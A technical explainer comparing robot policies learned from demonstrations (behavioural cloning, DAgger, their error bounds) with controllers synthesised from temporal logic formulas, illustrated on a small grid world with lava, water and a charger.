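# Safe policies from demonstrations and from temporal logic specifications: guarantees, adaptability and data

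## Two sources of a policy: demonstrations and temporal logic formulas

A policy, or controller, is a rule that chooses the next action of an agent, such as a robot arm, a vehicle or a simulated character. It bases the choice on what the agent observes and, if the agent has memory, on what came before. Designers can write a policy by hand, or they can derive one from demonstrations or from a temporal logic formula. Learning from demonstration uses recordings of a human expert doing the task. Its basic method, behavioural cloning, trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the expert's observation. Formal synthesis uses a formula in temporal logic, a notation for what must always, eventually or never happen, and computes a policy whose runs satisfy the formula in a model of the agent's world.

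In both families, the agent has to finish its task without breaking a rule about the order or timing of events. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes an office robot that surveys every room, recharges between rounds, stays off an epoxy floor and visits the kitchen every hour. A map with the epoxy area crossed out would be enough to keep the robot off that floor, because the rule applies to each moment separately. To follow the rule about recharging between rounds, the robot has to choose its next move based on what it has done since it last charged.

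A designer with this problem usually has either recordings of good runs or a formula. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, observe that non-experts often find complex specifications too hard to write, though people can demonstrate the task by operating the robot. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, argue that demonstrations come with no guarantee and cannot define a long, composite task both precisely and briefly. These researchers all work with formal methods, so their view of what imitation lacks represents only one side of the field.

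A run is one execution of the task from start to end, and its horizon, H, is the number of decisions in it. A demonstration is a recorded run of an expert, as a sequence of observations and actions. Some authors leave out the actions. Watanabe and colleagues, for example, define a demonstration as the sequence of facts that held during the run. That is enough to infer the task, but a cloning algorithm needs actions to copy.

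### A wet robot on a small grid

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | carpet | junction | corridor | charger |
| Middle row | lava | water | lava | lava |
| Bottom row | lava | start | lava | lava |

A robot on this grid moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step, and a run ends when it reaches the charger. It must never touch lava. It may enter water, but must then dry on the carpet before it charges. The task is a simplified version of one in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017), which uses a larger grid of coloured tiles.

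The expert goes up through the water to the junction, left to the carpet, back to the junction, and then right along the corridor to the charger. This path takes six moves, so H = 6. Skipping the carpet would shorten the path to four moves and still avoid the lava, but the robot would arrive wet.

The expert turns left the first time it reaches the junction and right the second time. A deterministic policy that observes only the current cell cannot reproduce both turns. To do so, a policy must also remember whether the robot is wet. For their version of the drying rule, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two bits of history: whether the robot is wet and whether it has recharged while wet.

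People can also leave out the drying rule when they describe the task. *L\*LM* (2024) uses this omission as its running example, on an 8-by-8 grid with the same kinds of tile. Its written instructions mention the lava and the recharge tile but not the drying rule, though a detour in the demonstrations implies it.

### Labels and linear temporal logic

A temporal logic formula refers to facts, and a labelling function connects those facts to the world by mapping each state to the set of facts true in it. The grid needs four facts: lava, water, carpet and charger. The water cell gets the label {water}. The start, the junction and the corridor all get the empty set ∅, so a formula over these four facts treats them alike. Read off one label per cell and the expert's run becomes

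∅, {water}, ∅, {carpet}, ∅, ∅, {charger}

while the four-move shortcut becomes

∅, {water}, ∅, ∅, {charger}.

A specification is a formula that every run either satisfies or violates. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues treat a specification as the set of runs it permits, so joining two specifications with "and" leaves the runs in both sets.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds such formulas from single facts, the usual connectives (¬ for not, ∧ for and, ∨ for or, → for implies) and a few time operators.

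| Operator | Name | Holds at a given step when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ holds at the following step |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds now or at some later step |
| G φ | always | φ holds now and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds for ever and ψ need never come |

X and U suffice to define the other temporal operators. F φ is short for "true U φ", G φ for ¬F ¬φ, and φ W ψ for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. Nesting operators gives the patterns that robot tasks need most. For example, GF kitchen requires the robot to return to the kitchen infinitely often, and G(request → F response) requires a response to follow every request.

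The order of the symbols changes a formula's meaning. G ¬epoxy keeps a robot off the epoxy floor at all times, whereas ¬G epoxy only requires the robot to be off the epoxy at least once. In one example in their tutorial, Tumova and colleagues print ¬G epoxy where they describe a robot that must avoid the floor. They are specialists, so anyone who writes a formula for a real machine could make the same mistake.

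The meaning of a formula can also depend on what counts as a step, because that determines what "next" refers to. The grid has one label per move. Tumova and colleagues instead start a new step only when the set of true facts changes, and they note that other authors sample at fixed time intervals.

The whole task on the grid is the formula

φ = G ¬lava ∧ G(water → (¬charger W carpet)) ∧ F charger

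In words, the robot must never touch lava; whenever it is in water, it must stay away from the charger until it has reached the carpet; and it must eventually reach the charger. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write their drying rule with operators that refer to the past, but the rule means the same thing. LTL formulas apply to infinite sequences, so we can treat the robot as staying at the charger forever once it arrives, with the last label repeating.

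In the expert's run, with the start as step 0, the robot is in water at step 1, on the carpet at step 3 and at the charger at step 6, and every part of φ holds. In the shortcut, the robot reaches the charger at step 4 without having been on the carpet since it was in the water, so the middle part of φ fails, and therefore φ does too.

### Safety and liveness

The lava rule and the drying rule are safety properties, which means that something bad never happens. A run violates a safety property at a definite step, and nothing the robot does later can undo the violation. On the shortcut, this happens at step 4. F charger is a liveness property, which means that something good eventually happens. A robot that has paced between the junction and the carpet for a thousand moves has not violated F charger, because it may still reach the charger later.

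This is why the drying rule uses W. Using U would require a wet robot to visit the carpet eventually, which adds a liveness requirement to a safety rule. A robot that gets wet and never charges satisfies the rule with W.

It also means that safety alone is easy to achieve. A robot that moves back and forth forever between the start and the water follows both safety rules, since it never touches lava and never charges while wet, but it never finishes the task. A report that a policy committed no violations therefore means little without knowing how often the policy finished the task.

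Adding a deadline turns F charger into "reach the charger within H moves", which can fail only at move H. An observer can therefore tell by the end of a run of fixed length whether each part of the formula was satisfied. A policy's violation probability is then the probability that one such run breaks the specification by entering lava, charging while wet, or missing the deadline.

### Signals and robustness

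Yes-or-no facts suit a grid. A robot among people has distances, speeds and clock times to respect, and for these there is signal temporal logic (STL). Its basic statements are thresholds on real-valued signals, and its operators carry explicit time intervals. If d is the distance in metres to the nearest person, then

G_[0,10] (d ≥ 0.5)

means "stay at least 0.5 m from people for 10 s".

STL also defines robustness, a number that measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the robustness of a threshold condition v ≥ ε as v − ε. Negation flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. G takes the minimum over its time interval, and F takes the maximum.

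If the robot's closest approach to anyone during the ten seconds is 0.7 m, the run's robustness is the minimum of d − 0.5, which is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. If the closest approach were 0.4 m, the robustness would be −0.1. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states the theorem that positive robustness implies that the signal satisfies the formula, and negative robustness implies that the signal violates it.

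The size of the score takes more care to interpret. Because G takes the minimum over time, a robot that passes someone at 0.7 m for an instant scores the same as one that stays at 0.7 m for the full ten seconds. Joining a distance rule and a speed rule with "and" compares metres with metres per second as bare numbers, so the choice of units can decide which rule sets the score. A score of 0.2 is a margin on one run, not a probability, and the next run may go differently.

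### Three things "safe" can mean

Researchers in both families describe policies as safe, and they may have a proof, a probability or a test record in mind.

If every move in the grid model lands on the cell the robot aims for, a policy that repeats the expert's six moves satisfies φ in every run the model allows, and a complete check can prove this. The proof covers all runs of the model, including those nobody has tried, but nothing that the model leaves out. Tumova and colleagues warn that strong theoretical guarantees often rely on strong assumptions or conservative formulations of the problem, or require a lot of computation.

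Now suppose the floor is slippery, so that one upward move in a hundred slides sideways in the start cell and the water cell, which have lava on both sides. Every route to the charger goes up through both cells, so no controller can guarantee φ, and the specification is no longer realisable. We can only bound the probability of violating it. If slips are independent and happen nowhere else, the expert's route has a violation probability of 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 per cent, and no policy can go lower. Like the earlier proof, the bound of 2 per cent is a mathematical claim, and it depends on the figure of one slip in a hundred being right.

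The third claim is a measured success rate, which can be found without a model by running the policy, say, a hundred times and counting the successes. A policy with a true violation probability of 1.99 per cent will show no violations in a hundred independent runs about 13 per cent of the time. A hundred runs without a violation support only an upper bound of about 3 per cent on the violation probability, at 95 per cent confidence, and that bound carries over to real use only if the tests sampled the conditions the robot will meet there. Falsification, a search for inputs under which a system breaks its specification, can find more failures, but Manganaris and colleagues point out that a search that finds none proves nothing. The measured rate also depends on how the testers define success, because if it means arriving at the charger, the wet four-move shortcut counts as a success every time.

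These claims do not correspond exactly to the two families. An engineer can try to verify a cloned policy against a formula, and can run a synthesised controller on a real floor and count its failures. A proof about a poor model may also be less useful in practice than a long, accurate test record.

### What to compare

We first compare demonstrations with formulas on their guarantees. For any method, we can ask which of the three claims it supports, for which parts of φ, and under what assumptions about the robot and its surroundings.

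The two sources also differ in adaptability. Suppose the owner of the robot on the grid replaces it with a waterproof one and drops the drying rule. Deleting the middle part of the formula makes the four-move run legal, but the recordings all still show the detour. In both cases the designer still needs a new policy, and the work required to get one depends on the method.

Changing the rule is also a different test from changing the surroundings under the same rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give an example of changed surroundings, on a simplified grid without the water. They learned a reward function, a score that the agent tries to maximise, from demonstrations of "recharge while avoiding lava". On the original grid, maximising it led the agent safely to a charging tile. When they removed one charging tile and kept the same reward function, the highest-scoring path ran through the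 lava, although a safe path existed.

Finally, the two sources differ in the data, models and human effort they require. One demonstration on the grid supplies six observation-action pairs, and someone who knows the task has to produce it. Synthesis requires no recorded demonstration, but it does require a map of the twelve cells, the effect of each move, a label for every cell, and a person who can write φ without leaving out the carpet.

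## How behavioural cloning works and what its error bounds say about safety

In behavioural cloning, a designer collects n demonstrations of H decisions each, which gives nH observation-action pairs. The designer also picks a policy class Π, the set of candidate policies, such as all those that one neural network can represent with different weights. Training searches Π for the policy that best predicts the recorded actions.

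A policy π assigns a probability π(a | x) to each action a when it observes x. The usual measure of how badly it predicts is the log loss,

loss(π) = −Σ log π(a | x)

where the sum runs over all nH recorded pairs. A recorded action that had probability 1 under the policy adds nothing to the loss. One with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Minimising the loss selects the policy under which the recordings are most probable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, writes the same objective with a history of observations and a task condition as inputs, where the simplest version has only the current observation.

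This calculation uses neither the labels nor the formula. It penalises a wrong prediction beside the lava as much as one on open floor, so the policy can learn about lava only from where the expert went.

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. This assumption fails here because each action the trained policy takes affects what it observes next. Suppose the clone turns right at the junction while still wet. It is now in the corridor and wet, a situation that no recording contains, because the expert always dried off first. A person would turn back, but in the recordings the robot always goes right in the corridor. Xu, Li and Yu (2019) bound this shift in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* for a setting without a fixed horizon, where a discount factor γ gives later steps less weight. The difference between the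 states the clone visits and those the expert visits is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average difference in their actions, which is a factor of 99 when γ = 0.99.

### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell proved the classical bound for runs of fixed length in 2010. Let ε be the average probability, over the states in the expert's runs, that the clone would choose a different action from the expert. Let J be the expected total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

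J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + H²ε

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate the theorem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and note that its bound is tight, since on some problems the extra cost grows with the square of the horizon.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a short informal derivation. If the clone errs with probability ε at each step, its first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it loses all H − t + 1 steps from then on. Summing over t gives an expected loss of at most H²ε. With ε = 0.001, the expected loss is 4.9 steps for H = 100 and 18.8 for H = 200, so doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the loss.

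A violation probability behaves better than this, because a run that breaks the specification counts once however early it goes wrong. Up to its first mistake, the clone does exactly what the expert would have done. It can only break a rule that the expert would have kept if it makes at least one mistake, and the probability of that is at most Hε. So

P(clone violates) ≤ P(expert violates) + Hε

In the example, the probability of at least one mistake roughly doubles, from 9.5 per cent for H = 100 to 18.1 per cent for H = 200. Long runs still require a very low error rate. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so keeping Hε below 1 per cent for that hour requires an error rate below about one in 3.6 million decisions.

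### Asking the expert for corrections

In the same paper, Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects data in the states that the clone itself reaches. The designer first trains a clone on the expert's recordings and runs it, and the expert then labels each state it visited with the action they would have taken. The designer adds these pairs to the dataset, retrains on all of it, and repeats the cycle, finally keeping the policy that did best in validation. On the grid, if a clone wandered into the corridor while wet, the expert would label that state "go left", which no ordinary demonstration supplies.

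DAgger's guarantee replaces H²ε with μHε plus a constant, where ε is the error on the states the policies themselves visit. μ (written u by Ross and colleagues) is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, μ is small and the cost grows only linearly with the horizon.

Safety depends heavily on whether a mistake can be undone. The expert can rescue a wet robot from the corridor by sending it back to the carpet, but a step into lava is irreversible. If the cost of a run is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, a step into lava puts μ at its maximum of 1, so DAgger's bound of μHε is no better than plain cloning's Hε. DAgger also requires someone to run an unfinished policy and let it make mistakes, on the real machine or in a simulator. Ross and colleagues let the expert control a share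 of the steps in early rounds, mainly to keep poor early policies from filling the dataset with irrelevant states.

Does the quadratic growth come from cloning, or from the problem itself? The example with which Ross and Bagnell showed their bound to be tight does not settle this, because it concerns one particular bad policy. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that ordinary cloning solves that example perfectly from a single demonstration. They therefore looked for a limit on every possible learner, in tasks with a finite set S of states and an expert whose policy may differ from one step to the next. With a deterministic expert, cloning has an expected extra cost of at most about

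|S|H²/n

up to a constant factor. The |S|/n part reflects how often the clone meets a state that no demonstration covers, and the H² part comes from compounding. They also proved a matching lower bound. For any learner there is some task on which it does this badly, even if it may query the expert during n runs of its own. In a state that never came up, the learner has no information about the expert's choice or about where each action leads. In the worst case, then, DAgger cannot beat cloning.

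Given an exact model of how actions change the state, Rajaraman and colleagues reduce the error for a deterministic expert by a factor of at least √H, ignoring constants, where H is the number of steps in a run. For 100 steps, that is a factor of at least 10.

### Why log loss can remove the horizon

Most robot policies do not learn a separate rule for every step. They use one network throughout the run, so what they learn at step 5 also applies at step 50. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this sharing changes the result. Let R be the largest total reward that a run can earn. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the demonstrations, the clone's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

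8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

The bound does not depend explicitly on the horizon H. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then R = H and the bound is linear in H. If the class also has a separate policy for each step, log |Π| grows in proportion to H and the bound becomes quadratic again, consistent with the result of Rajaraman and colleagues.

The proof treats a policy, together with the world it acts in, as a probability distribution over whole runs, and minimising the log loss fits that distribution to the expert's runs. Foster and colleagues then consider the probability that clone and expert disagree at least once in a run. This probability is the same whether the clone or the expert is in control, because the two runs coincide up to the first disagreement. The proof therefore does not have to convert an error rate on the expert's states into one on the clone's states, the step that added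 the extra factor of H in the older argument.

Minimising the number of wrong predictions can achieve the same rate as minimising log loss, but only if training fits the demonstrations perfectly. If the fit falls slightly short, H multiplies the shortfall, which does not happen under log loss.

Foster and colleagues also prove that querying the expert gives no general improvement in this setting, though it can help for particular policy classes. In one of their constructions, the expert's first move is very complicated and the follow-up is simple, so a learner that can query the expert doesn't have to learn the first move and instead learns how to recover from getting it wrong.

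Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They cloned neural-network experts with networks of the same architecture, so Π contains the expert. On a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap to the expert did not grow as the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps. It did grow on a task of closing nested brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues think this is because longer bracket sequences need a more complex policy, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity rose with length.

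### Turning a bound into a violation probability

The result that matters most for safety is an intermediate step in that proof. With probability at least 1 − δ,

D²(clone, expert) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over runs. To compute it, take the square root of each run's probability under the clone and under the expert, square the difference, and add up over all runs. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no run in common. Some textbooks halve the sum, which would change the numbers below.

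Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. "The run breaks the specification" is such an event, so

P(clone violates) ≤ P(expert violates) + total variation distance

Under the convention used here, total variation distance is at most D, the square root of D², which gives a bound that a designer can calculate.

With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 demonstrations, the logarithm of 1,000,000/0.05 is 16.8, so D² is at most 2 × 16.8/10,000, or about 0.0034, and D is at most 0.058. Cloning therefore adds at most 5.8 percentage points to the expert's violation probability. On the slippery version of the grid, where the expert fails in 1.99 per cent of runs, the clone would fail in at most 7.8 per cent, provided Π contains the expert.

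The inequality contains no temporal logic formula, so it covers every specification at once, including a drying rule that nobody wrote down. This is an advantage of demonstrations, but the bound can never fall below the expert's own failure rate, and it applies only if the demonstrations are independent runs under the conditions in which the robot will work.

For a deterministic expert, the bound improves much faster with more data. Suppose there are no slips, so the expert always produces the same run, and the clone departs from it with probability p. Then D² equals 2(1 − √(1 − p)), which is at least p, so D² bounds the probability of a departure without a square root. Foster and colleagues prove a bound of 4R·D² for all deterministic experts, including those acting in a random world. If a satisfied run counts as a reward of 1, then R = 1, and the bound on the added violation in the example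 drops from 5.8 to 1.3 points.

| Demonstrations | Added violation, any expert in Π | Added violation, deterministic expert in Π |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 100,000 | 1.8 points | 0.13 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.58 points | 0.013 points |

An expert whose choices vary is harder to copy because small differences in frequency are hard to detect. If the expert turns left in 50 per cent of cases and the clone in 51 per cent, their runs differ by one percentage point in total variation, but D² is about 0.0001, so it takes on the order of 10,000 observations to tell them apart. If the expert always turns left, a single right turn is enough to identify the clone.

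But a million policies is a very small class. A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2^32,000,000 settings, so log |Π| can be as large as about 22 million. With 10,000 demonstrations, the bound on D² would then be about 4,400, even though D² cannot exceed 2. Foster and colleagues extend their analysis to infinite classes, and for linear policies the number of features replaces log |Π|. For a large network, though, such a bound is more useful for predicting how error changes with data and horizon than for certifying a particular robot. Running the finished policy and counting its failures gives a usable figure that does not depend on |Π|.

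Human experts also make mistakes. A learner can still clone such an expert, mistakes included, at the slower rate, but the clone inherits the violations. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies how to recover the intended policy from noisy demonstrations. It assumes that the expert acts at random with probability η at each step, and that the learner knows both η and the distribution of the random actions. Even so, the bound on D² grows by a factor of at least (1 − η)^−(H+2). For η = 0.01, or one random action per hundred decisions on average, this factor is about 2.8 when H = 100 and about 24,000 when H = 1,000.

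### Continuous actions

The grid has four actions, but a robot arm's forces and velocities vary continuously. If the expert always commands 0.500 m/s in some state and the clone always commands 0.501 m/s, their actions never match, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum, even though the robots move almost identically. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that no learner can make these distances small for deterministic policies with continuous actions, so the bounds above do not carry over.

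A designer can round each action to one of a finite set of values and then use log loss. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyses this approach, which also requires the designer to limit the rounding error.

Without such a change, a small error can grow at every step. If a deviation increases by 10 per cent per step, an error of one micrometre becomes 1.4 centimetres after 100 steps. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow this way even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. On some such systems, any smooth, deterministic clone has an error in execution that is exponentially larger, in H, than its error on the expert's data. Adding noise that doesn't depend on the state makes no difference, and neither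 does replacing cloning with another algorithm that learns only from the same recordings.

The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The recordings are not enough to tell which system the learner is controlling, so any clone that imitates well destabilises one of the two. A policy that did nothing would be stable in both cases, but it would not imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a system, ordinary cloning with squared error drifted so far that sending no commands eventually worked better.

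Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself may be unstable, then on some systems no method that learns only from expert recordings avoids exponential error growth. They also show that plain cloning works if the expert is smooth, keeps the system stable, and produces runs that are spread widely enough through the space of states. Consistency was an advantage with a small set of discrete actions, but here a very consistent expert can be a poor teacher, because all the recordings follow nearly the same path and contain no corrections.

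*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that roboticists already used. In the first, action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before it observes the state again. If the system is stable without feedback, deviations shrink while a chunk runs, and the clone cannot amplify them by reacting wrongly. For long enough chunks, the error over a run is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, whatever the horizon. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's stability constants. The proof also assumes that the learned policy would be stable in the dynamics that it implicitly predicts.

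In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, success rose sharply when the robot executed slightly longer action chunks, while training the policy to predict further ahead had little lasting effect. The robot's low-level controller tracked commanded positions, which provided the stability the theorem requires. On a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

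Researchers still disagree about why chunking helps. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the common explanation, that a policy has fewer opportunities to compound its errors if it decides less often. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) casts doubt on this, finding that a delayed policy, which bases its actions on past states without committing to chunks, reduces compounding error just as much. It attributes the benefit to predicting the expert's actions from past states.

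Chunking reduces safety in a way these error measures don't capture. A robot that executes ten actions a second in chunks of eight moves for 0.8 seconds without responding to new observations, such as a person stepping in front of it.

The other remedy changes the data by adding random disturbances to the expert's commands before the robot executes them, while recording the commands the expert intended. The expert keeps correcting for the disturbances, so the recordings show how to recover. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing such runs with undisturbed ones. They prove that the error over a run is then at most proportional to the horizon times the error on the mixed data, even for systems that are unstable without control. The bound requires smooth dynamics, a smooth expert who keeps the system stable, and noise below a certain level. In simulated locomotion tasks, the method did about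 as well as DAgger without running an unfinished clone. Near a hazard, though, the disturbances themselves could cause a safety violation.

These theorems limit how far the clone strays from the expert's path, and the robustness margin of signal temporal logic can turn that limit into a bound on the probability of violation. Suppose the rule is to stay at least 0.5 m from a person who stands still, and every run of the expert stays at least 0.7 m away. The clone can break the rule only if it strays at least 0.2 m from the expert's path. Zhang and colleagues measure error as the expected sum of squared deviations over a run, capped at 1 per step. By Markov's inequality, the probability of straying 0.2 m or more is at most that error divided by 0.2², or 0.04. An error of 0.0004 would keep the violation probability to at most 1 per cent. If the expert passes people at exactly 0.5 m, there is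 no margin, and the same error gives no such guarantee. The constants in the theorems are unknown for most robots, so a designer would have to measure the error over complete runs.

### A policy that cannot tell wet from dry

The main bounds of Foster and colleagues, including the one used above to limit the violation probability, assume realisability, which means that Π contains the expert's policy. On the grid, this assumption fails for a natural choice of input.

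Suppose the policy observes only the current cell. Every demonstration contains both of the expert's turns at the junction, left when wet and right when dry, so the same observation appears equally often with each action. If the policy goes left with probability p, the two turns in each demonstration add −log p − log(1 − p) to the loss. This is smallest at p = 0.5, however many demonstrations there are.

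This clone is wet when it first reaches the junction. In half of its runs it turns right and charges while wet. In the other half it goes to the carpet, dries, returns to the junction and chooses at random again, so only a quarter of all runs reproduce the expert's six moves. With a deadline of six moves, the clone arrives late in another quarter of runs, which brings the violation probability to 75 per cent.

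The bound of Foster and colleagues does not apply here because it requires the expert to be in Π, and no policy that sees only the cell matches the expert. The best policy in Π produces the expert's run with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. With p = 0.5, the squared Hellinger distance to the expert is exactly 1, and more data cannot reduce it. With p close to 1, the robot would rarely charge while wet, but it would shuttle between the junction and the carpet for a long time before charging.

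DAgger does not solve the problem either. The expert would label the junction "left" when the robot arrived wet and "right" when it arrived dry, but the policy would still receive the same cell as input in both cases.

Ordinary checks can miss this failure. The training loss and the loss on held-out demonstrations are both 2 log 2, or about 1.39, per run, so they show no sign of overfitting. A designer would also expect a loss above zero if the expert sometimes varies the route. A test that counts only arrivals would pass both this clone and the wet shortcut. *Physical AI* warns more generally that low imitation error does not guarantee success once a policy acts on its own, and it lists history length as one thing to check when imitation fails.

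Some evidence suggests that missing information matters well beyond toy examples. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied tasks in which the learner observes less than the expert does. Behavioural cloning's error grew strongly with the horizon, and DAgger's grew less. Foster and colleagues had found little growth on similar tasks when the policy class contained the expert. *To Distill or Decide?* suggests that a policy class without the right policy may be a more fundamental cause of horizon dependence than a shortage of demonstrations.

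Adding history to the input fixes this. If the policy also observes whether the robot is wet, the junction becomes two situations with one correct action each. The expert is then back in Π, the loss can fall to zero, and a single demonstration covers every situation that the expert meets. Observing the previous cell would also work on this grid, because the expert arrives at the junction from the water the first time and from the carpet the second, but it would fail on a map where the expert entered the junction from the same cell both times. Observing the time step would work too, with a left turn at step 2 and a right turn at step 4, unless the robot stalled for one step and reached the junction at step 3, a situation the demonstration doesn't include.

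Giving the policy the whole history avoids having to choose which parts to include, but it enlarges the policy class. With twelve cells and four actions, there are 4^12 deterministic policies that depend only on the cell, so log |Π| is 16.6. Adding the wet-or-dry bit doubles the number of situations and raises log |Π| to 33.3. A robot that makes six moves from a fixed start can have up to 1,365 different histories when it chooses a move, and a policy class that treats each one separately has a log |Π| of about 1,900. The number of demonstrations required by the bound rises almost in proportion to log |Π|. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* reports a similar difficulty with policies that take the full history as input, and attributes it to exponential growth in the number of possible histories as they get longer.

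A single wet-or-dry bit is enough memory for the drying rule because it records exactly what the rule depends on, but a designer who has never thought of the rule has no reason to include the bit. If the rule is written as a formula, the designer can compute the necessary memory from it, in the form of an automaton.

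## How a controller is synthesised from a formula on a finite model

The simplest kind of synthesis starts from a formula and a transition system, which lists a finite set of states, the actions available in each, the state each action leads to, and the facts that are true in each state. On the grid, the states are the twelve cells and the actions are the moves. In the standard method, as Tumova and colleagues describe it, a solver translates the formula into an automaton, combines the automaton with the transition system into a product, searches the product for a run that satisfies the formula, and extracts the controller from that run.

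### From formula to automaton

An automaton reads a run one label at a time and keeps only the information it needs to judge the rest. For the grid task, we can build one by rewriting the formula after each label, so that it always states what the remainder of the run must satisfy. The rewriting uses three identities:

G a = a ∧ X G a

F a = a ∨ X F a

a W b = b ∨ (a ∧ X (a W b))

Each identity separates a requirement on the present step, which the current label settles, from a requirement on the following step.

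Before the robot moves, all of φ remains to be satisfied, and an empty label changes nothing. Entering the water adds the obligation ¬charger W carpet, which lasts until the robot reaches the carpet. The formula becomes false if the robot reaches the charger under that obligation or ever touches lava. If the robot reaches the charger without the obligation, it fulfils F charger. Only four different remaining formulas can occur, and each becomes a state of the automaton.

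| State | What remains | ∅ | {water} | {carpet} | {charger} | {lava} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | φ | dry | wet | dry | charged correctly | violated |
| Wet | φ ∧ (¬charger W carpet) | wet | wet | dry | violated | violated |
| Charged correctly | the two safety rules | – | – | – | charged correctly | – |
| Violated | false | violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The last five columns give the next state for each label. Dashes mark labels that cannot occur, because a robot that has charged stays at the charger. If it could leave, the automaton would need a fifth state for a robot that has charged and then got wet again.

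On the expert's run, the automaton passes through dry, wet, wet, dry, dry, dry and charged correctly. On the four-move shortcut, it passes through dry, wet, wet, wet and violated.

Rewriting the formula is not enough for a goal such as GF carpet (return to the carpet infinitely often). The remaining formula is GF carpet after every label, whether or not the robot ever reaches the carpet, so the automaton must also record progress. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) presents a solver whose automaton states store both the remaining formulas and any other information needed to decide acceptance.

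### The product and the backward search

Each state of the product pairs a cell with an automaton state, so the product has 12 × 4 = 48 states. A move takes the robot to a new cell, and the automaton then reads that cell's label. (In Tumova and colleagues' version, the automaton reads the label of the cell the robot is leaving, so it lags by one move but accepts the same runs.) Only nine of the 48 pairs can occur in a run that has not broken a rule. In such a run, the robot cannot be dry in the water, for example, or wet on the carpet.

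The goal is the pair (charger, charged correctly). The solver finds every pair from which one move leads to the goal, then every pair from which one move leads to those, and so on. For each pair, it records that move.

| Moves to the goal | Cell | Automaton state | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | charger | charged correctly | none |
| 1 | corridor | dry | right |
| 2 | junction | dry | right |
| 3 | carpet | dry | right |
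| 4 | junction | wet | left |
| 5 | water | wet | up |
| 5 | corridor | wet | left |
| 6 | start | dry | up |
| 6 | start | wet | up |

The search reaches the initial pair, (start, dry), after six rounds, so a controller exists and the shortest solution takes six moves. The last column is the controller. It has two entries for the junction, left when wet and right when dry, whereas a policy that depends only on the cell can have just one. The automaton state, wet or dry, is the bit of memory that such a policy lacks, and the robot updates it by feeding each new label to the automaton.

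The table also has an entry for a wet robot in the corridor. This entry follows from the map and the formula, whereas DAgger needs an expert to supply it.

If every move works as modelled, the robot does not need the whole table. A fixed list of actions is enough for a deterministic model (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024, *Formal synthesis of controllers for safety-critical autonomous systems*), so the robot could carry out the six moves without observing anything.

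### Tasks that never end

Some tasks have no final state. Suppose the robot has to visit the water and the carpet infinitely often and never touch lava:

GF water ∧ GF carpet ∧ G ¬lava

For such formulas, solvers use a Büchi automaton, which accepts any infinite run that passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Manganaris and colleagues show a three-state automaton for a robot that must keep visiting two offices, and the same design works here. The states are "waiting for water", "waiting for carpet" and "both visited", and only the last is accepting. After both visits, the automaton returns to "waiting for water". The lava rule adds a fourth state for violations.

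No finite run can finish this task, so the solver searches the product for a lasso, which is a finite path (the prefix) followed by a cycle that contains an accepting state. On the grid, the prefix is the start cell, and the cycle is water, junction, carpet, junction. Repeating those four moves forever satisfies the formula. The junction again needs two entries, left when the robot must visit the carpet next and down when it must visit the water next.

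### Why the answer is correct and complete

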